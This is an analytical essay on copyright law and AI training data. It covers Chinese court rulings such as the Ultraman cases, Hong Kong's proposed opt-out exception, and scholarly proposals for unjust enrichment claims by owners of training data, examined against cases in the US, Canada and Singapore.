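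Lee wrote about the 2020 reform with Yangzi Li, then a doctoral student at CUHK, according to CUHK LAW. Their article, *The Pathway Towards Digital Superpower* (2021), appeared in the journal GRUR International more than a year before the release of ChatGPT, so it does not assess the training of today's generative models. It is unclear whether Lee supports Hong Kong's proposed exception or would want a similar one in mainland China.

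### The Ultraman decisions

Chinese courts have sometimes gone beyond the list. In 2011 the Supreme People's Court issued a policy document that allowed them to find fair use in special cases where innovation required it, using factors much like those in American law. In 2013 a Beijing court applied similar reasoning to Google's digital book search. It accepted that showing short extracts from a Chinese author's book was fair, but held that scanning the whole book infringed copyright. That is an unfavorable precedent for AI developers, who also copy entire works and show the public little or nothing of them.

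Two later cases concerned Ultraman, a giant superhero from Japanese television. A Shanghai company holds the Chinese rights to the character under licence. In the first case, decided by the Guangzhou Internet Court in February 2024, a website's AI drawing service produced recognisable pictures of Ultraman when users asked for them. The court held that the website's operator had infringed the rights of reproduction and adaptation. It ordered the operator to take measures such as blocking keywords and to pay 10,000 yuan, about $1,400. The rights holder had also asked the court to have Ultraman material removed from the training data. The court refused because the operator used another company's model and had not trained it. The ruling therefore did not address training, as Ma, Xu and Wu (2026) point out in *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026*.

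The Hangzhou case involved a platform where users could upload pictures and train small add-on models, which adjust a larger image model to draw a particular character or style. Users had trained these models on Ultraman and shared them. The Hangzhou Internet Court held the platform liable for contributing to its users' infringement because it should have noticed such a famous character and could have taken steps to prevent the copying. The court awarded 30,000 yuan, and a higher court upheld the result in December 2024.

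According to Ma and colleagues, the Hangzhou court treated data input and training as fair use and therefore refused to order the deletion of data related to Ultraman. This is the most favourable statement on training that developers have from a Chinese court, but its use to them is limited. Chinese judgments do not generally bind other courts, and the ruling is hard to reconcile with Article 24, which lists no exception for training. The facts also give weak support for a broad rule, because people who train an add-on model on Ultraman pictures usually want it to draw Ultraman. In Japan, that aim would take the copying outside Article 30-4. Ma and colleagues conclude that fair use depends on the circumstances and evidence in each case, including how far the training transforms the original works.

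### The illustrators' case against Trik AI

A suit in the Beijing Internet Court concerns training more directly. Four illustrators had posted their drawings on Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media platform, and then noticed that Trik AI, an image generator associated with the platform, was producing similar pictures. They sued in 2023, alleging that the companies behind Trik had trained it on the drawings without permission. The court heard the case in June 2024 but is not known to have delivered a judgment.

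The Guangzhou court was able to avoid ruling on the training itself. The judges in the Trik case will find that hard if the illustrators can prove that Trik's developers used their drawings, but they could still decide the case on narrower grounds, such as the platform's terms of use or the similarity of particular pictures.

### Draft laws and Hu Kaizhong's objection

Some Chinese scholars have turned to AI legislation as a faster route than revising the Copyright Law again. In a model law, a team led by Zhou Hui calls for fair use, statutory (compulsory) licensing, or both. A March 2024 draft by Zhang Linghan's team goes further and would make training fair use if the training's purpose or function differs from the work's original one and the training passes the last two parts of the three-step test. If enacted, either proposal could supply the law that item 13 of Article 24 requires, but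 both are academic drafts without legal force.

Hu Kaizhong, a law professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, takes the opposite view. At a symposium in July 2026, he argued that most AI training in China fails the legal standard for fair use and urged stronger protection for owners, according to MLex's *Chinese scholar challenges AI industry's fair-use defense in copyright debate* (2026). Hu is also deputy director of a research centre under the National Copyright Administration, the agency responsible for revising the implementing regulations. His remarks do not commit the agency, but they matter to developers, who increasingly rely on fair use.

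Scholars who favour fair use argue that the copies are incidental to learning patterns, that the model puts the works to a new use, and that no company could negotiate with millions of owners. Opponents reply that most training serves private profit and that free use would deprive owners of legitimate income. Some opponents prefer a statutory licence, though it would be expensive to run and someone would have to decide how to divide the money among the owners of a vast number of works.

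Hu's conclusion is the stronger reading of the present law. The arguments for fair use are mostly arguments for changing Article 24, and the Hangzhou ruling does not make up for the missing item. 叶, 赵 and 陆 (2026), lawyers at the firm Han Kun, also warn that loading and storing works on servers for training may well infringe the reproduction right. 赛迪研究院, a research institute under China's industry ministry, complains in *AI领域数据合理使用的司法实践与产业启示* (2026) that there are still no detailed criteria for when training counts as fair use.

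### Opt-out or fair use

An exception with an opt-out should give developers more certainty than fair use, because they can check the conditions before copying anything. Under fair use, a developer learns whether its copying was lawful years later, after a judge has weighed the evidence on market harm. The licensing carve-out in Hong Kong's proposal would remove part of this advantage. A bill would have to settle which schemes are "relevant", and what happens to a dataset if an owner opts out or a scheme opens after the developer has made its copies. Otherwise, a developer that met the conditions when it copied could soon be unsure of its legal position.

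Opting out is easy for owners if one statement covers everything they have published, but difficult if they must mark every copy of every work. A newspaper with its own website can manage it, but a photographer whose pictures appear on hundreds of other people's pages probably cannot. Under fair use, owners don't need to opt out, but they have to sue to enforce their rights, which requires knowing that somebody copied their work. The awards in the Ultraman cases would hardly pay for a long dispute over a training set. Hong Kong's duty to disclose sources could help by giving owners some of the evidence that Getty lacked in London.

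An opt-out system would require developers to check reservations and licensing schemes and keep records in advance. This work burdens small firms most, as Hong Kong's technology groups complained, although standard machine-readable signals would reduce it. Fair use requires little of developers at the start but may lead to expensive legal disputes later. A large company can set money aside for a lawsuit or a settlement, while a start-up might not survive a lawsuit it would eventually have won.

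## Unjust enrichment as a claim for owners of training data

An owner who sues over AI training may lose because a copyright exception applies, or may win very little, as in the Ultraman cases. In an article that appeared online in January 2026, Li and Lee propose a claim in unjust enrichment instead, which lets a claimant recover a benefit that the defendant gained at the claimant's expense without legal justification. In the textbook case, someone who receives a bank transfer meant for another account has to return the money despite having done nothing wrong. The remedy is restitution, which courts measure by the defendant's gain rather than by the claimant's loss, as they do for damages.

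### Why Li and Lee look beyond copyright and privacy

Li and Lee's main objection to copyright is that it harms one side whichever way courts rule on training. If courts hold that training is unlawful, developers may have to stop using works without consent, which could hold back innovation. If courts allow it, owners lose control of their works and the chance to sell training licences. Li and Lee want a claim that avoids this choice by letting owners recover money from developers without proof or admission of wrongdoing.

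The choice is less stark than they suggest. A court that finds infringement can award money without stopping the use. Anthropic settled the claims over pirated books and went on developing models.

Privacy claims have a different weakness. Crawlers collect personal details along with everything else, but American judges have dismissed such claims against AI developers because the plaintiffs could not show a concrete injury. It is unclear whether training on someone's data harms that person, and what the remedy should be if it does. In *P.M. v OpenAI* and *J.L. v Alphabet*, internet users therefore asked for restitution as well as damages.

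Actors and singers may also have a right of publicity, which lets them control the commercial use of their name, face or voice. This right is mainly useful against advertisers and often does not fully cover non-commercial deepfakes. English law has no such right, so celebrities there rely on passing off, a claim against traders who mislead customers, for instance about an endorsement. In *Lehrman v Lovo*, two American voice actors sued a company that had trained an AI system on their voices. In July 2025 the court upheld their publicity claim but dismissed their unjust enrichment claim because New York's publicity statute displaced it. Li and Lee admit that such rulings severely restrict their proposal.

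Lee discussed unjust enrichment claims in China and the United States in his 2025 talk at Durham University, "Copyright and Other Property Interests in Training Data". He also covered personality rights, which in China protect a person's name, image and voice. Whether personal data is property is disputed, and the plaintiffs in *P.M.* had to argue that it is.

### The claim step by step

Li and Lee take their framework from English law, especially the work of the legal scholar Peter Birks. Under it, a court asks whether the defendant gained a benefit, whether the gain came at the claimant's expense, whether it was unjust and whether the defendant has a defence.

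The developer's benefit is the easiest element of an unjust enrichment claim to prove. A developer that scrapes the web saves licence fees and gets a better model. Li and Lee attribute the improvement of OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 3 over its predecessor partly to more comprehensive training data, and say that models trained on protected data such as medical records tend to be more reliable than those trained only on public data. These examples show that the data is valuable as a whole, but not that any one person's data is.

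Li and Lee count lost licence income and sales lost to the model's output among the owner's losses. They also infer losses from the growing number of lawsuits, which is weak evidence because people can sue over losses they never suffered. They include harm to reputation and to authors' moral rights, such as the right to be credited. One of their examples is Clearview AI, which scraped billions of photographs from social media to build a face recognition system for the police. Restitution is a poor fit for this kind of harm because damage to a person's reputation is not a gain that the developer could hand back.

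A gain also needs to be unjust for a recognised reason. Li and Lee discuss mistake, failure of consideration (roughly, when the basis for a payment or transfer falls away) and deficient consent. They see a mistake when people accept the terms of a platform such as Meta's without realising that the company will train on their posts. This is doubtful, because people who don't read a contract are usually still bound by it, and the contract gives the company a reason to keep the benefit. Deficient consent fits scraping much better. Some developers now let owners opt out, but they had already trained earlier models on the works without asking.

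The developer may have a defence if it had a licence, including a Creative Commons licence, or if the law otherwise permitted what it did. Li and Lee group fair use and other exceptions under "statutory limitation", a phrase that more often refers to time limits. They also consider whether the scraping was lawful. An American appeals court sided with a company that had scraped public LinkedIn profiles after LinkedIn invoked the federal computer fraud statute. European data protection law is stricter. Li and Lee mention but do not analyse change of position, a defence for people who spent the benefit in good faith. A developer that spent the money it saved on computing might well raise this defence.

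### Restitution and other remedies

An author who has never sold a training licence may struggle to prove a loss, so ordinary damages could be small. An injunction would stop the use, which Li and Lee fear would harm innovation. They argue that restitution spares the owner from proving a loss, can exceed that loss and discourages free riding. They add that a court might impose a constructive trust, under which the developer would hold its gains for the owner.

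This combines two claims that English lawyers usually keep apart. In the first, the claimant recovers a benefit that came from them, such as a mistaken payment, without having to prove a wrong. In the second, a court takes the defendant's profits beyond the claimant's loss, mainly when the defendant committed a wrong such as copyright infringement. Li and Lee want the easier proof of the first claim and the more generous remedy of the second. For the recovery of profits, they cite section 42 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement* on restitution, which they report requires the claimant to show protected ownership and misappropriation.

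An owner who wants the developer's profits would therefore have to prove something very close to infringement. Owners who can prove infringement don't need the new claim, because copyright law in England, Hong Kong and the United States already lets them ask for the infringer's profits.

### What one illustrator might recover

Li and Lee call the valuation of intangible assets the major challenge. The following figures are invented. An illustrator has 2,000 drawings in a training set of 500 million pictures. Developers that buy licences pay $1 per picture, so the illustrator has lost $2,000 in fees. The developer has made a profit of $400 million from the model, and a court attributes a quarter of it to the pictures and the rest to engineers, chips and marketing. If every picture counts equally, the illustrator's share is:

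$400 million × 0.25 × (2,000 ÷ 500 million) = $400

The share of the gain is only a fifth of the lost fee. It would be larger than the fee only if the profit exceeded $2 billion, and if the model lost money, there would be no gain to share.

Birks offers another measure, the expense that the defendant inevitably saved. Here the developer saved $2,000, the same amount the illustrator lost. Restitution would then give the illustrator no more than damages would, though the illustrator might not have to prove that the developer would have bought the drawings. The developer could still reply that it would have left out these drawings rather than pay for them, so the expense was not inevitable.

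Equal shares are also a convenient fiction. If the developer retrained the model without the illustrator's drawings, it would hardly change, so by this test the drawings contributed almost nothing. The same is true of nearly everyone else's pictures, yet the model could not exist if all of them were removed.

Game theory has a formula for such cases, the Shapley value, which averages what each contributor adds across every order in which they could join. An exact calculation needs a result for every combination of contributors, and the number of combinations grows from eight for three works to more than a billion for thirty. Approximations exist, but they usually estimate each contributor's effect on a model's accuracy, which a court would still have to convert into money. Li and Lee conclude that lawyers and computer scientists need to develop better methods.

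Large owners with distinctive data have a much better case. The discussion site Reddit has licensed its content for Google's and OpenAI's AI tools, according to *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), a case note by the law firm Loeb & Loeb. The court found it plausible that a scraping tool had caused Reddit to lose a licensing deal with Perplexity. But owners like Reddit can already negotiate, so they need a new claim less than the illustrator does.

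### Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan's fair price

Ayelet Gordon-Tapiero and Yotam Kaplan, both at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, had already built a similar claim from American law in *Generative AI Training as Unjust Enrichment* (2025). They separate unjust gains from wrongful ones. A thief's gain is wrongful, and a court can take all of it, including later profits. They illustrate an unjust gain with a passing doctor who saves the life of a patient who has fainted in the street. The patient did nothing wrong, but the doctor never agreed to work for free, so the patient owes her the normal fee.

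They argue that developers owe creators a fee in the same way. Creators could not have waived payment for a use that nobody foresaw when they published their work. A court would set the price by imagining the contract the parties would have made. Since the developer must be willing to sign it, the price could never be high enough to stop the training. Owners would get money but no veto, an arrangement that resembles a compulsory licence except that judges would set the rates.

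The comparison is also meant to solve the problem of tracing a work's contribution to the model. A doctor earns her fee even if the patient dies, and by the same reasoning creators would not need to prove that their work improved the model.

This is a neater answer than Li and Lee's call for research, but the analogy is strained. The doctor treated that particular patient, while a novelist writes for readers and has no dealings with the developer. A court would still have to set a price, and a developer would pay very little for one picture if it could easily use another.

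Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan would favour professionals over amateurs, because people who share their thoughts on a personal blog presumably don't expect to be paid. This would reduce the number of claims, but it does not match what developers pay for, since much of Reddit's value lies in conversations among unpaid users.

They see another advantage in enforcement. Copyright is territorial, but foreign courts will often enforce an American judgment for unjust enrichment, so American companies would not bear the burden alone.

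### Whether the gain came at the owner's expense

English law applies this requirement more strictly than Li and Lee describe. In a 2017 case about overpaid value added tax, the UK Supreme Court held that the claimant must suffer a loss through providing the benefit, and that "incidental benefits alone" are not enough. Investment trusts had paid the tax to their managers and wanted to recover money from the tax authority. The court treated the trusts' payments and the managers' dealings with the authority as separate transactions, so the trusts had transferred nothing to the authority.

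The illustrator still has the drawings after a crawler copies them, so the loss is a licence fee, which the developer owed only if it needed permission. Li and Lee hoped to avoid the question of whether permission was needed, but a court has to answer it to decide what the owner lost.

### Getting round the limits of copyright

Copyright expires, and it leaves facts and styles free for everyone. If every unpaid benefit were unjust, Studio Ghibli could charge for the use of its style, and a publisher could charge for novels whose copyright has expired. Li and Lee avoid this by limiting their claim to "protected data". The limit is sensible, but a court must then decide what copyright protects and against which uses.

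In the United States, section 301 of the Copyright Act preempts, or displaces, a state-law claim that concerns the kind of work copyright covers and asserts a right equivalent to copyright. Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan accept that this rules out claims about collecting data or generating output. They argue that training itself is different because it neither copies a work nor adapts one. This is doubtful because the computer loads copies of the works into memory throughout training.

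Courts have mostly rejected the claim. In December 2025 a federal judge in New York held that copyright law preempted the publisher Ziff Davis's unjust enrichment claim over OpenAI's training. The judge followed two earlier Californian rulings, in the *GitHub* and *Andersen* cases, according to Sookman (2025), a Canadian lawyer's commentary. A group of YouTube creators did not oppose the dismissal of their own unjust enrichment claim against OpenAI in March 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Gets State Claims Cut From YouTubers’ Copyright Lawsuit* (2025).

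Reddit did better against Anthropic. In March 2026 (Crowell & Moring, 2026), a federal court in California held that copyright law did not preempt Reddit's claims and sent the case back to state court. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2026) explains that the unjust enrichment claim survived because Reddit alleged that Anthropic had bypassed technical safeguards. But in the SerpApi case, Loeb & Loeb report, another federal court held that circumvention did not make the claim different enough from copyright infringement, and dismissed it.

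Even the ruling for Reddit would do little for an illustrator with an ordinary website, because it depended on the allegation that safeguards were bypassed. A robots.txt file may not count as a safeguard. The judge in the Ziff Davis case compared it to a "keep off the grass" sign, though he was applying a different statute. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Tries to Keep Reddit Scraping Row in Federal Court* quotes an intellectual property lawyer as saying that Reddit wanted to avoid a pure copyright fight "because those claims are harder to prove". Reddit has more reason than most to avoid one, since its users wrote most of what is on the site.

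Canada may provide a better test, because section 301 does not apply there. According to Sookman (2025), an Ontario court in late 2025 refused to dismiss for lack of jurisdiction a suit by the *Toronto Star* and other newspaper publishers against OpenAI. The publishers claim copyright infringement, unjust enrichment and breach of contract. The court has not yet decided whether any of these claims is sound.

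### Whether a permitted use can be unjust

Singapore looks like the most promising place in Asia for Li and Lee's argument. Its Court of Appeal accepted in *Esben Finance v Wong* (2022) that lack of consent can by itself make a gain unjust. The case concerned unauthorised payments from company bank accounts. Leow and Liau (2023), in *A pyrrhic victory for unjust enrichment in Singapore*, describe the court's acceptance of this ground as unheard of elsewhere in the common law world.

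The court set two limits on claims based on lack of consent, according to Singapore Courts' *Time Bars and Novel Factors in Unjust Enrichment*. Claimants cannot rely on lack of consent if they have another established claim, or if the defendant has a legal basis for keeping the benefit. A High Court judgment (Singapore Courts, 2024) applies the first limit even if the other claim is out of time. The judgment also rejects proprietary remedies for unjust enrichment, which leaves little room for the constructive trust that Li and Lee suggest.

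These limits leave almost no room for a claim over training on copyright works. If the training infringes, the owner has a copyright claim and cannot claim unjust enrichment. If section 244 permits the training, the developer can argue that the Act gives it a legal basis.

An owner might answer that an exception makes the copying lawful but doesn't settle who should keep the profit. That answer is not absurd, since the bank transfer shows that a gain can be unjust without wrongdoing. But legislators can require payment when they want it, and Singapore's Parliament attached no fee to commercial analysis. A judge who ordered payment anyway would undo that decision. UKSC Blog notes that in the British tax case, too, the Supreme Court held that a statutory refund scheme would have excluded the claim in any event.

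The same reasoning applies to Japan, where an owner who suffers unreasonable prejudice should invoke the proviso to Article 30-4 rather than claim unjust enrichment. Hong Kong's proposed opt-out would also make it harder to call a use unjust, because the owner could have refused it.

Li and Lee acknowledge that fair use could become a "robust defence" against both copyright and unjust enrichment claims if judges accept it for training. They also say that judges in the pending American cases had not yet indicated a view, but judges had done so in the Anthropic and Meta rulings of June 2025, before the article appeared. JD Supra's *Out of the Shadow Library* (2026) reads both rulings as suggesting that training may be fair use, so the defence is already stronger than Li and Lee assume.

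Li and Lee's proposal has more scope where copyright exceptions do not apply, such as when a company trains on voices or personal details. Even there, a court may find that a publicity or privacy statute displaces it, as in *Lovo*. For copyright works, a legislature could get closer to what Li and Lee want by permitting training and requiring a fee. Courts would then not have to trace a developer's profits to individual drawings, though dividing the fee among owners would still be difficult. Lee's abstract for Durham University anticipates wider reforms to align the interests of many stakeholders, but names none in particular.
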